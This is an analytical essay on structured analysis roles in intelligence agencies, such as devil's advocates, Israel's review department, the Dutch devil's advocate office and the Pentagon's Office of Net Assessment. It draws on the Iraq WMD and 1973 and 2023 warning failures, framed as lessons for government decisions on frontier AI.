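# Structured analysis roles in governments deciding on frontier AI

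## What structured analysis roles are, and how to judge them

A structured analysis role is a post, unit or binding rule meant to improve how a government reasons, rather than to supply facts or make the decision. Examples include a post whose holder must argue against the prevailing view and a rule that requires analysts to state how sure they are. The best-documented examples come from American intelligence and defence. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) calls the years from 1972 to 1976 unmatched for innovation in intelligence analysis. Many of those innovations then disappeared, and the agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 Iraq War.

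Such roles might help governments with the decisions they now face about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Officials have to decide whether to require pre-release access (government use or testing of a model before the public can use it), whether to limit a release, when to apply export controls, and what to do after an incident.

### The errors such roles should catch

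Analysts make some errors that more information does not correct. They interpret new facts in light of what they already believe, mistake repetition for confirmation, and neglect slower-moving questions to keep up with daily events. The American assessment of Iraq in 2002 had all three problems and helped prompt the reforms of 2004.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal summary of their joint judgement, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, held biological weapons and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical ones. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence that it had tried to rebuild a nuclear capability after 1991, and no biological or substantial chemical stockpiles. The president appointed a commission to explain the failure.

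The WMD Commission (2005), in *Case Study*, thought it was reasonable for analysts to suppose at first that Iraq was hiding weapons again. After the 1991 Gulf War they had learned that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than any agency had estimated, and Iraqi officials had kept deceiving inspectors since. Over time the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. Their treatment of some high-strength aluminium tubes is the clearest example. Most agencies judged that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraqi officials said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts dismissed this as a cover story, and so treated even evidence against their theory as support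 for it.

The agencies also took false reassurance from reports that agreed with one another. Nearly all their intelligence on mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. People inside the agencies raised serious doubts about him, but nobody passed these on to Secretary of State Colin Powell before he addressed the United Nations. Cooper (2005), in *Curing Analytic Pathologies*, a study for the CIA's in-house research centre, describes a habit that compounds such errors. Analysts often start a new assessment from the conclusions of the last one, which Cooper calls "layering", and the agencies seldom re-examine finished reports.

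For *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), Treverton and Gabbard of RAND interviewed analysts across the agencies and found that the vast majority of their work was current and tactical, answering questions more than building deep understanding. Some analysts applauded this because it gave policymakers what they wanted, but more complained. Cooper traces the habit to the years after the Soviet collapse, when policymakers moved from crisis to crisis, military commanders wanted constant support, and long research had few regular customers. On Iraq, the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, made matters worse. Short articles leave little room to explain doubts, and a run of them on one topic looks like mounting evidence even when they all rest on the same source.

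Better reasoning would not have fixed everything, since the commission blamed poor collection as well as poor analysis. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It thought the agencies could have been less wrong and, more importantly, more candid about how little they knew. Helping agencies do both seems a realistic aim for a structured analysis role.

### Analysts and principals

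A principal is the senior official analysts write for, who makes the decision. Some agencies intercept communications, take satellite images or recruit sources, and analysts combine the results. The agencies then compare views, and the principal receives the analysis as a daily brief, a formal estimate or an answer to a question. Treverton and Gabbard point out that readers of such analysis range from the president to local police.

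The people who write the analysis usually do not choose the policy. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had managed wartime intelligence research, made the classic American case for this separation in a 1949 book. He had resigned from the State Department in 1946 after it scattered his research staff among the bureaus that ran policy. Davis, who served under Kent at the CIA, reports in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that Kent thought good administration could cure most of the problems of working directly for policy officials, such as trivial errands. But he saw no cure for the tendency to bend analysis towards what the boss hoped or feared.

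Kent knew that separation could leave analysts unaware of what a principal is trying to decide, and that such analysts write reports nobody uses. He called ignored intelligence "useless" and conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. His compromise was to keep analysts administratively separate but in constant contact with the people they served.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a branch of intelligence analysts, attacked this compromise in a review the same year. He complained that Kent treated the future as already settled, so that analysts merely told planners what would happen. Kendall wanted analysts to tell elected leaders and their appointees what they could influence. In his view, an analyst should not predict that General de Gaulle would take power in six months, but should set out which factors would decide the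 matter and how outsiders could affect them. He also objected that analysts barred from domestic affairs can never compare current American policy with an alternative.

There is still no agreement on how closely analysts should work with policymakers. The think tank fp21 describes the American arrangement as a firewall and cites decades of reviews that recommend closer collaboration. Davis (2003), in *Analytic Professionalism and the Policymaking Process*, called the analyst's part in policymaking "very much a work in progress". The question matters for structured analysis roles because people who challenge a plan have to know what the plan is. Analysts who sit far from the principal may deliver papers late or answer the wrong question, but those in the principal's own office depend on the person whose view they are supposed to question.

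### Four kinds of role

Most structured analysis roles belong to one of four kinds:

- A unit that studies long-term questions. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment began work in 1973 with the task, as a commentary from the think tank CNAS (2025) describes it, of giving the secretary of defense independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union.
- A unit that challenges judgements. The CIA created its Red Cell after the attacks of September 2001 to write deliberately unconventional analysis.
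- A rule that sets standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203 obliges American analysts to meet common requirements, such as stating their sources, their uncertainty and the alternatives.
- A system that scores forecasts. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which teams put probabilities on world events and the organisers compared these with what happened.

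Each kind has a characteristic weakness. Staff who study the long term are spared daily requests, but their findings may not bear on any particular decision. A challenge to consensus achieves little unless somebody has to answer it. Standards apply to every analyst, but analysts may comply in form only. Scoring measures accuracy directly, but it works only for questions that will have a clear answer by a known date. Treverton and Gabbard distinguish puzzles, which the right information would solve, from mysteries, which concern the future and which no information can settle now. Whether Iraq had banned weapons in 2002 was a puzzle, while how a rival government will behave in fifteen years is a mystery, and a forecast about it can't be scored until then.

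Cooper doubts that reorganisation does much good. He traces the failures to ingrained habits inside the agencies and argues that orders from the top cannot restore curiosity or expertise. He would put the effort into recruitment, mentoring, time for research and routine review of past work. His argument is strongest against a new unit that sits beside the ordinary analysts without changing their work, and weakest against scoring, since he wants the agencies to check their old judgements.

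### A technique at work

People in these roles and ordinary analysts can both use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods that make their reasoning visible so that others can check it. In the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, an unnamed analyst recommends them for dealing with complex events, ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind.

One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, from Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The book collects articles first written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Drawing on experiments in cognitive psychology, Heuer argued that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely and look for evidence that supports it. They usually find plenty, but fail to notice that most of it would support other answers too. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives an eight-step method for correcting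 this.

Suppose a courier's website lists a parcel as delivered, but it isn't on the doorstep. The first step is to list the possible explanations. The second is to list the evidence, including one's own assumptions and anything one would expect to find but doesn't. The third is to put both into a matrix and work across the rows, asking how well each item of evidence fits each explanation.

| Evidence | Courier went to the wrong house | Thief took it | Housemate took it in |
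|---|---|---|---|
| Website gives 2 pm as the delivery time | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Thieves have taken other parcels in the street this month | Irrelevant | Consistent | Irrelevant |
| Nobody was at home between noon and six | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Courier's photograph shows an unfamiliar doormat | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The website entry fits every explanation, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not with what. In step four, the analyst moves these items to a separate list and rewords the explanations if necessary. In step five, the analyst goes down each column looking for evidence *against* that explanation. The wrong house has no marks against it, theft has one and the housemate has two, so the wrong house ranks first. Counting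 the supporting evidence would have tied the wrong house with theft, and someone who had just heard about the thefts would probably have settled on theft.

Step six tests how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. Here it depends on the doormat in the courier's photograph. If the courier attached the wrong photograph, nothing counts against theft any longer, and the recent thefts make it the better guess, so the analyst should check the photograph first. In step seven the analyst reports how likely all three explanations are, including the less likely ones, and in step eight names future events that would change the ranking. A neighbour bringing the parcel round would settle the question, while a week without word from the neighbours would make theft more plausible.

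The method cannot find an explanation that nobody has listed, such as that the courier kept the parcel and photographed a stranger's doormat. Heuer warns that people are poor at thinking of every possibility. He also says they should not rule out deception merely because they see no sign of it, since a competent deceiver leaves few signs.

The matrix also depends on the analyst's judgment of each entry. An analyst who had drawn one up for Iraq's aluminium tubes would have seen that their possible use in centrifuges did little to rule out rockets. But an analyst already sure of Iraqi concealment could have marked the evidence for rockets as consistent with a centrifuge programme and a good cover story. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," Heuer writes, and in his closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he cautions that assumptions may drive a conclusion more than evidence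 does. The matrix records the doubtful step in writing, so a colleague can dispute it. Heuer called the procedure "proven", but a 2016 RAND review found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether such techniques improve analysis.

### Three tests

Three questions help to judge any structured analysis role. Did it continue after its founder left? Did principals use its work in an identifiable decision? Is there evidence that judgement improved?

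A role survives if it keeps doing its job after the official who created or first led it leaves. Keeping its name is not enough, since a later head may give the staff different work. Organisation charts, budgets and directives usually show whether a role has survived.

It is harder to establish that an analysis was used. This requires a particular decision, and a document or testimony showing that the principal had the analysis and weighed it. A principal who reads a challenge and rejects it for stated reasons has used it. General praise in a memoir is weak evidence of use, and so is the volume of reports produced. Cooper observes that the agencies had no effective measure of the value of intelligence to decision-makers, so they set priorities by the data they collected and the reports they produced.

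Showing that a role improves judgement requires comparing people who worked with it to people who worked without it, or comparing many forecasts with what happened. A single success or failure proves little, because one in five of the events that a good forecaster rates 80 per cent likely will not happen. The usual measure of forecasts, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. It takes a long run of such scores to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

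A role can pass one of these tests and fail another. A unit with a budget line and a powerful patron may last for decades even if nobody acts on its papers. A principal may rely heavily on a unit because its head shares the principal's opinions, so more use could come with worse judgement. Kent worried about slanted analysis of this kind. Analysts may also reason better while the principal decides badly. Cooper notes that good intelligence does not guarantee good decisions, though poor intelligence can corrupt a sound process. Sometimes a role closes but its method remains in use. Marchio traces criteria that American agencies still use to evaluate their reports back to 1975, even though many initiatives of that decade vanished.

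It is much easier to check whether a role has survived than whether it has improved anything, so people can mistake its long life for proof of its worth. Before 1970 the agencies tried to assess the accuracy of their own judgements systematically, through "postmortems" and "validity studies". This could have provided better evidence, but they eventually abandoned the effort.

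## Devil's advocates after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising Israeli and American intelligence. Officials in both countries concluded that their analysts had settled on a shared view and stopped questioning it. Both governments considered creating a devil's advocate, a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing judgement. Israel set up an office in its military intelligence service that was still operating fifty years later. American officials studied the idea for sixteen months, and there is no record that they reached a decision.

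### Colby's proposal in Washington

The American agencies knew that Syria was massing troops near the Golan Heights and that Egypt was holding exercises, but they thought the troops were there to defend against an Israeli attack and the exercises were normal training. On 4 October the agencies called major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future" in their joint watch report. CIA analysts judged in the agency's bulletin for 6 October that an attack would make little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president.

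William Colby had been director of central intelligence, the official who ran the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies, for about a month. On 27 October he wrote to Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Colby accepted Kissinger's view that the agencies had the facts but misinterpreted them, and said that they needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". Kissinger was likely to welcome this, because in June he had urged Colby to make analysts set out alternative interpretations and asked him not to send consensus language.

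Colby told his staff to design a system, and in December they gave interim recommendations to the interagency board. One was to create a challenge mechanism outside the agencies, because analysts who watch a long confrontation grow used to it and reinforce one another's opinions. Someone wrote in the covering memo that "everyone wants a challenge mechanism" and predicted a quarrel about the details. In January 1974 Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham thought the idea deserved further trials, especially on estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. An appointed dissenter could write a contrary annex to such an estimate, clearly labelled as artificial.

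The staff's Product Review Division, which evaluated the agencies' reports, took until November 1974 to produce a proposal. The division focused on whether the idea could work in practice rather than weighing every argument for and against it, so it interviewed current and former managers of analysis. It also interviewed national intelligence officers, the senior specialists who had taken charge of estimates when Colby abolished the Office of National Estimates. The old office had a board whose members questioned every draft, and some of them in effect served as devil's advocates. After the change, nobody did this routinely, and analysts who spent most of their time on daily reporting also drafted the long-range judgements.

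### Why the managers objected

Most of the people interviewed opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Many thought that analysts and their supervisors should argue over a paper as they wrote it, and that a separate office would do this less well. Others pointed out that papers for the National Security Council often had very short deadlines. The interviewees also disagreed about timing, with some wanting an advocate to step in before the analysts started writing and others once there was a draft to attack.

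Several managers disliked the artificiality of the role. They thought a devil's advocate would take more and more extreme positions because he and everyone else knew he was playing a part. The objection is serious because people judge an argument partly by whether the speaker believes it. Colleagues learn nothing from the mere fact that an appointed dissenter disagrees, and they can easily dismiss a good argument as part of his job.

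Another objection, made by George Carver, who led the national intelligence officers, was that a contrary position would confuse policymakers. One of his officers asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with such a position, other than worry, when the agencies had no grounds for thinking it correct. But both wrote intelligence and were predicting how its readers would react, and the interviews were mainly with writers. Kissinger had asked for alternatives, and when the CIA's in-house research centre studied national estimates in 1977, many readers made clear that they wanted all the informed views they could get.

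Some managers would accept a devil's advocate in special cases. A former head of CIA analysis thought one was useful when the minority view, if correct, would have very serious consequences for the United States. A veteran of the old estimates office thought analysts should state their judgments as firmly as the evidence allowed, but add a worst-case analysis when an error would be very damaging.

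The options in the division's study ranged from a single temporary challenger, through a panel of "three or four very impressive and knowledgeable figures", to a new office as large as the whole body of national intelligence officers. The study reported that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the ones "least likely to have a real impact" on the analysts. This finding applies to any role whose design depends on the consent of the people it will criticise. Managers can accept a reviewer whose subjects and timing they control, but such a reviewer may never examine the judgements that most need a challenge.

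Richard Shryock, who headed the division and had led its inquiry into the October failure, responded within days by redefining the challenger's purpose as helping analysts rather than presenting dissent to customers. His inquiries had shown that analysts suffered from preconceptions, self-reinforcing consensus and the pressure of daily reporting. A challenger would remind analysts that they might have overlooked or unconsciously suppressed something important. He would not need to know more than the analysts, as long as he did not share their preconceptions or read all the current intelligence.

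In Shryock's version, nobody has to send a contrary paper to the president, so policymakers are less likely to be confused. The role is also less artificial, because a reviewer can ask what an analyst has missed without pretending to believe the opposite. The drawback is that an analyst can ignore the challenge without the principal ever hearing of it.

Carver attacked the scheme in a memo of 12 February 1975 titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are, and that doing so showed "a rather disquieting lack of confidence" in the analysts. This was a weak argument, because a devil's advocate is useful even if majorities are usually right, as long as nobody can tell in advance which ones are wrong. His stronger argument was that his officers already had the job of encouraging full debate. He agreed that they had to take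 particular care over papers that were nearly unanimous or touched vital American interests.

Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who had succeeded Graham, sent Colby a compromise the same month. The national intelligence officers would make sure that papers included minority views, and would report the main disputes. Their chief, Carver, could appoint a devil's advocate for a paper that was unusually important, made clearly controversial judgements, or would probably do serious harm if it was wrong. The advocate would be a senior officer who followed the paper from start to finish and collected other people's dissents. In the gravest cases, the advocate and the responsible officer would report to Colby or the board in writing. Wilson was sensible to limit the role to papers that mattered, but he gave the power of appointment to Carver, who had just argued against having a devil's advocate.

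No document shows that Colby replied. He encouraged unorthodox analysis and may have been content for the officers to follow Wilson's advice informally, but the advice led to no office or directive. The better-known Team B exercise of 1976, in which outsiders challenged the CIA's view of Soviet strength, had separate origins.

In 1977 the CIA created the Senior Review Panel, which was close to the panel that the division had listed. Its first three members, a former ambassador, a retired general and an academic, independently reviewed major papers for the head of the agency's analysis. They were to act as devil's advocates, suggest other conclusions, and pick out questions that deserved competitive analysis, in which two teams judge the same question separately. In 1982 the chairman of the council that produced national estimates asked the panel about using devil's advocates more systematically.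 Its members called the record mixed. They thought the technique could make analysts examine evidence more thoroughly and make readers more aware of uncertainty, but they expected difficulty getting other agencies to take part. They recommended a trial on one or two subjects, eight years after Graham had started such trials.

American intelligence agencies created permanent roles for challenging their analysis only after the attacks of September 2001. The CIA set up its Red Cell, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, appointed a devil's advocate. The change had again required a major failure and a director who wanted it.

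### Israel's review department

After the 1973 attack on Israel, an official Israeli commission of inquiry blamed the country's military intelligence. *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", 2023), published by the Israeli army's press, Maarachot, is a history of the office created in response. David Sternberg, one of its three authors, used to head the office, and the other two also served in Israeli intelligence, so they write as sympathetic insiders. They also trace two other remedies to the inquiry: a procedure for dissenting papers, and separate research by several agencies, whose conclusions could then compete.

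The office began work in 1974 in the Military Intelligence Directorate. Its formal name translates as the review or control department, but Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". A list of archive papers in the Maarachot history suggests that the reviewers started inside the research department whose work they examined, and that the head of military intelligence ordered a separate department for them in March 1984. The department is small, and several of its heads have been colonels. Its staff write papers and speak in meetings but cannot change an assessment, and the principals decide what to make of their arguments.

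Sternberg and his co-authors distinguish four ways of working, all of which the department has used.

| Approach | What the reviewers do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate (*ipcha*) | Argue the opposite of the prevailing assessment | A complete rival thesis |
| Shadow | Analyse the same intelligence independently and give their real opinion | A complete parallel thesis |
| Alternative thinking | Look for questions and explanations that nobody is pursuing | A complete thesis on different lines |
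| Peer review | Test how well the existing argument holds up | Notes on its strengths, weaknesses and unclear points |

An *ipcha* paper starts with a short statement of the prevailing view. If the research division judges that Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer, the reviewers take the position that it does. They collect every observation, assumption and argument that supports that position and leave out whatever contradicts it. Heuer warned analysts against gathering evidence this way, but the reviewers do it on purpose, so that a neglected explanation gets its best case. Like a lawyer for a client, they argue the position whether or not they believe it, and the principal acts as the judge.

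Writing the opening statement of the prevailing view is harder than it sounds, because estimates are often vague. The Maarachot history gives the example of a judgement that the likelihood of war has risen because of the danger of miscalculation. This does not tell the reader whether the likelihood is now high. If war comes, the analysts can say they warned of it, and if it doesn't, they can say that the likelihood was low or that Israel acted on their warning. Reviewers who have to summarise the estimate in a few lines will notice such problems, which may be useful even when nobody accepts the opposite thesis.

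The *ipcha* method is also the most artificial of the four. If the department always argued the reverse of the official estimate, it would predict war whenever the estimate predicted quiet, whether or not a war was coming. The principal would then learn nothing from the fact that the department had written such a paper, and would have to judge it entirely on its evidence, which the reviewers had selected. Shadow analysis avoids this because the reviewers report what they actually think. If they agree with the research division, the principal can be more confident, and if they disagree, the discussion can concentrate on the points in dispute.

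The reviewers have sometimes gone back to the evidence. After the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, broke out in 2000, analysts disagreed about whether the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat had planned it or been carried along by events. Yossi Ben-Ari, a senior intelligence officer, later said he shut himself in a room for about a month and searched all the intelligence for an order from Arafat to start the uprising or carry out attacks. He found none, and concluded that the heads of military intelligence were wrong to say that Arafat had instigated it.

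The department has to choose how confrontational to be with the analysts it reviews. Reviewers can get attention by working in secret, collecting tips in corridors and publishing without warning. But a small office depends on analysts for information, and they may stop inviting it to discussions. Reviewers who work with the analysts and show them drafts are easier to listen to, but find it awkward to say anything harsh. Shlomo Kashi, a former head of the department, recalled that opponents attacked its papers in discussions for resting on conjecture, and that the department was much worse at persuading than at analysing.

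Sternberg and his co-authors argue in the Maarachot history that the department should not be judged by how often it is right. If such a small department were regularly more accurate than the whole research division, it would make sense to replace the division with it. The department's job is to draw attention to exceptions and to warn. They are right that a devil's advocate who is wrong most of the time can still be worth having, but their argument leaves open how anyone would find out that the department was useless. One could compare the research division's forecasts on questions the reviewers had challenged with its forecasts on similar questions they had not, though this would take years of records.

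The department's old papers would be hard to score one at a time. In October 1984 it issued a paper on a unilateral withdrawal from Lebanon with the subtitle "Why not?" Israel did withdraw unilaterally, but only in May 2000. In March 2011, early in the Syrian uprising, the reviewers judged that Syrians' fear of instability would keep President Assad in power, and in July they expected him to survive by leading reforms. He stayed in power until December 2024, but by fighting a civil war. Some papers went beyond analysis and gave the kind of policy advice that Sherman Kent wanted American analysts to avoid. In May 1986, for example, the reviewers recommended sending messages to Syria after an attempted bombing in London.

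The department has survived several reorganisations. *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), Kobi Michael's review of the department's history for INSS, a research institute in Tel Aviv, attributes its ups and downs partly to how much each head of military intelligence valued it. One of them, Tamir Hayman, decided to make it a civilian body. Sternberg and his co-authors found that it was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the department's head, but they acknowledge that heads of the research bodies are among those who doubt its value. Attempts to copy it in Israel's other two intelligence services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, failed, as did an attempt to create a joint office for all three.

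### Before the Hamas attack of October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. The army published its own inquiries in February 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to the army, the main failure was that neither it, the Shin Bet nor the political leadership had considered that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. Hamas had come close to launching one in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, but Israeli intelligence learned this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners.

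IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found that many junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm and that their superiors ignored them. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, describes a young non-commissioned officer who warned her commanders in July 2023 that Hamas intended a massacre in the communities along the border. Over six months she wrote three warnings about Hamas exercises that simulated raids. Lawfare adds that army sources give a slightly different account.

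The head of the review department says that he too gave warnings. Israel's Channel 12 quoted a letter he wrote on 3 December 2023, eight weeks after the attack, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises the broadcast. By his account, he sent papers to all the decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September, disputing the basic assumption that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He thought Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He repeated the argument in a speech at an annual strategic assessment meeting on 26 September, and put it to the head of military intelligence in one of their weekly discussions on 27 September.

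The letter is on record, but it is the officer's own account, written after the outcome was known. The evidence for what he argued in September, and for who read it, is mainly his word. The Times of Israel reports no reply from any of the recipients, so it isn't known whether they rejected the argument, set it aside or never read it. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence at the time, was not hostile to the department. He had supported the publication of Sternberg's history and given it his annual prize for creative thinking.

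The officer's account is consistent with the army's finding that nobody considered a mass invasion. In the quoted passages of his letter, he predicts a "confrontation", which could have meant another exchange of rockets and air strikes, and does not mention fighters crossing the border in large numbers. Even a principal who believed him might have prepared for the wrong attack. A correct warning is also weak evidence for the method, because a department whose job is to contradict will sometimes be right. It would help to know how often the department had warned of a war with Hamas in years when none came.

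The junior soldiers had seen specific preparations but had little authority. The head of the review department could reach the most senior people in the country, but his argument, as he summarised it, rested on regional politics. Their evidence and his access together would have made a much stronger case. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024) cites a former head of the department as saying that analysts should draw a strategic warning from every kind of source, not from selected raw reports. Staff had instead passed on single reports without context, which could not make the danger clear. The article also attributes the failures to a hierarchy that suppressed dissent and a lack of respect for women and junior personnel.

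A review department could do even less in the final hours. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports the army's finding that military intelligence and the command responsible for Gaza received at least five warning signs that evening and night, one of them involving dozens of mobile phone SIM cards. Officials explained them away. Sternberg and his co-authors had already conceded that a small office cannot keep up with fast-moving events. The department's best chance of influencing decisions that night was to have weakened the assumption that Hamas was deterred well before then.

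### Devil's advocacy in the Netherlands

The Dutch Defence Intelligence and Security Service set up a devil's advocate office in 2008 to improve quality and make critical reflection a permanent part of its work. Claver and van de Meeberg (2021), in *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*, describe the office's results and difficulties over twelve years. They found that it grew from a check on analysis into a system for reviewing all of the service's work, from collecting intelligence to how customers received the reports. Managers got feedback on the service's performance as well as its judgements.

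This case study of one office can show that such an office is workable and that managers found uses for it, but not that Dutch assessments became more accurate, because it doesn't compare papers the office reviewed with similar papers it didn't. Claver is also an interested party. His essay *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, which he signs as the service's Devil's Advocate, gives more detail on how the office works.

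The office reports directly to the director of the service, has full access to information and chooses its own methods. At first Claver and his predecessors carried out dozens of reviews a year, mostly of finished reports, and discussed each one with the analysts. They try to test the logic of an assessment rather than prove it wrong, which makes the office closer to Shryock's idea, and to Israeli peer review, than to the *ipcha* paper. Claver defends this approach by citing research showing that genuine dissent, based on thorough investigation, improves decisions in a way that staged dissent does not. He also warns of "contrarian fatigue", when colleagues grow tired of being contradicted.

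The office then took on other tasks, examining how far the service relied on information from foreign allies, whether its analytical methods worked and how well its organisational processes ran. It also contributed to the service's training programmes. From 2012, when budgets were tight, it designed a system that linked spending to intelligence requirements and collected customers' feedback on reports. Some departments began to see the reviewers as management inspectors rather than colleagues. Claver says that steady support from senior leaders protected the office. This is plausible, but the Dutch office may have survived partly because it also helped those leaders to allocate money, which gave it a better claim on their support than criticising analysis alone would have.

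More recently its reviewers have started to examine data, models and algorithms as well as written assessments, because analysts now depend on automated processing of very large amounts of information. A reviewer who reads only the final report can't tell whether software has introduced a bias or a false correlation. Claver considers the technical knowledge this requires a significant challenge for the office, and Sternberg and his co-authors report a similar and growing gap in Israel. Claver also says that institutional dissent strengthens decision-makers' confidence in intelligence. That is a benefit only if the assessments have become more accurate, because otherwise decision-makers are surer of judgements that are no better than before.

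## The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, 1973 to today

In the autumn of 1973 the Pentagon opened the Office of Net Assessment, a small office that chose its own questions, looked decades ahead and could spend years on one paper, whereas a devil's advocate works on judgements that other people have already made. According to CNAS, the office grew out of an agreement between Kissinger, who was then pressing Colby for alternative interpretations, and the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger. Andrew Marshall, a strategist who had worked with Schlesinger at RAND, became its first director about six weeks after the attack on Israel. He stayed until January 2015, when he was 93.

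### Making a net assessment

A net assessment is a long-term comparison of two rivals that covers their strengths, weaknesses, trends and reactions to each other. American intelligence analysts study foreign countries but not American forces, which was one of Kendall's complaints about Kent's scheme. Marshall's staff could study both sides.

The office had no manual. Its chief of staff told the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, that a net assessment is more art than science. New analysts learned from a talk with the director and several hundred pages of reading. But the work followed a recognisable order, illustrated by one of Marshall's best-known assessments, which compared the forces of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in Central Europe.

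A net assessment begins with choosing which competition to study. The director picked subjects himself, often after meeting the secretary of defense, and a lot depended on how broadly he defined them. Comparing only the troops already in Germany would have left out the American divisions that had to cross the Atlantic, while comparing all American and Soviet forces would have been too general to be useful.

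Analysts then pick measures that matter to both sides. Tanks were easy to count, and the Warsaw Pact had far more of them. But NATO planned to stop those tanks largely with aircraft and anti-tank missiles, so the tank ratio was a poor guide to who would win. The number of days each side needed to bring up reinforcements was a better guide. A measure the rival ignores is also of limited use, because it can't explain the rival's actions.

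The third step is to trace the measures over decades, because a single count cannot show whether a lead is shrinking. The office paid for studies of military history partly for this reason, and one senior official told the inspectors that its older papers helped him think about what might happen next.

Analysts also look for asymmetries, the points where the two sides differ in kind. Soviet commanders had to wonder whether Polish troops would fight for them. American firms were better at electronics. The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had an enormous border to defend against bombers.

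The next step is to work out how the rival sees the balance. Soviet staff officers had their own ways of scoring weapons and predicting how a war would go. If they thought NATO was strong, NATO would deter them even if American analysts thought it was weak. This step requires people who can read the rival's military journals in the original language. Yang Zi's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, describes Marshall's approach as a mixture of history, economics, cultural studies and military analysis.

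The assessment ends with problems and opportunities. The office might point out that Soviet leaders fear low-flying bombers and spend heavily on air defence because of them, but it would not tell the secretary to buy a particular bomber. Every armed service has programmes to promote, and a secretary can more easily trust an office that has none. But a busy reader may finish the paper without knowing what to do.

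A two-page memo for the secretary could take less than a week, but a full assessment normally took many years.

### The contrast with systems analysis

The Pentagon already had analysts who told the secretary what to buy. Robert McNamara, secretary from 1961 to 1968, had brought in systems analysis, which compares the cost and effect of options for reaching a fixed goal. His staff used it to decide how many nuclear warheads were enough to deter a Soviet attack. They calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76 per cent of Soviet industry and that 800 would destroy about 77 per cent. Since the second 400 would cost as much as the first and destroy only about one percentage point more, it made sense to stop at 400.

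The calculation treats Soviet behaviour as fixed. It leaves out whether Soviet leaders would respond to 400 warheads by building shelters, missile defences or more warheads of their own, and whether they thought about deterrence as US officials did. A net assessment would start with those questions, but it would not produce a number that the secretary could put in a budget.

Systems analysis is also easier to check than net assessment. Its assumptions and calculations are written down, so a critic can change one and see how the answer changes. Net assessment depends more on the analyst's judgement, and Marshall's successors had no written method that an outsider could test.

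### The dispute over Soviet defence spending

Marshall's longest argument with the CIA was about the Soviet defence burden, the share of gross national product that the Soviet Union spent on defence. The country could have indefinitely sustained a burden of 6 per cent, which was close to the American figure in the mid-1970s, but a burden of 20 per cent would have starved the rest of the economy of resources.

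The Soviet government published a defence budget of about 17 billion roubles a year, which US officials did not believe, so the CIA made its own estimate. Its analysts counted tanks, ships and missiles, largely from satellite photographs, estimated what it would cost to make and run them in the United States, and converted the dollars into roubles. In the early 1970s this method put defence spending at 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet GNP.

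Schlesinger and Marshall thought the CIA's estimate that the military took 6 per cent of Soviet output was too low. By the CIA's own figures, the Soviet economy was a little over half the size of the American one, yet the Soviet Union was producing more of most kinds of weapon. A share that small was plausible only if Soviet arms factories were remarkably efficient, unlike most of the Soviet economy.

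In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet GNP spent on defence, to between 11 and 13 per cent, after learning that Soviet weapons cost far more in roubles than its analysts had assumed. Its count of the weapons hardly changed. The analysts had overestimated how efficiently Soviet factories made them.

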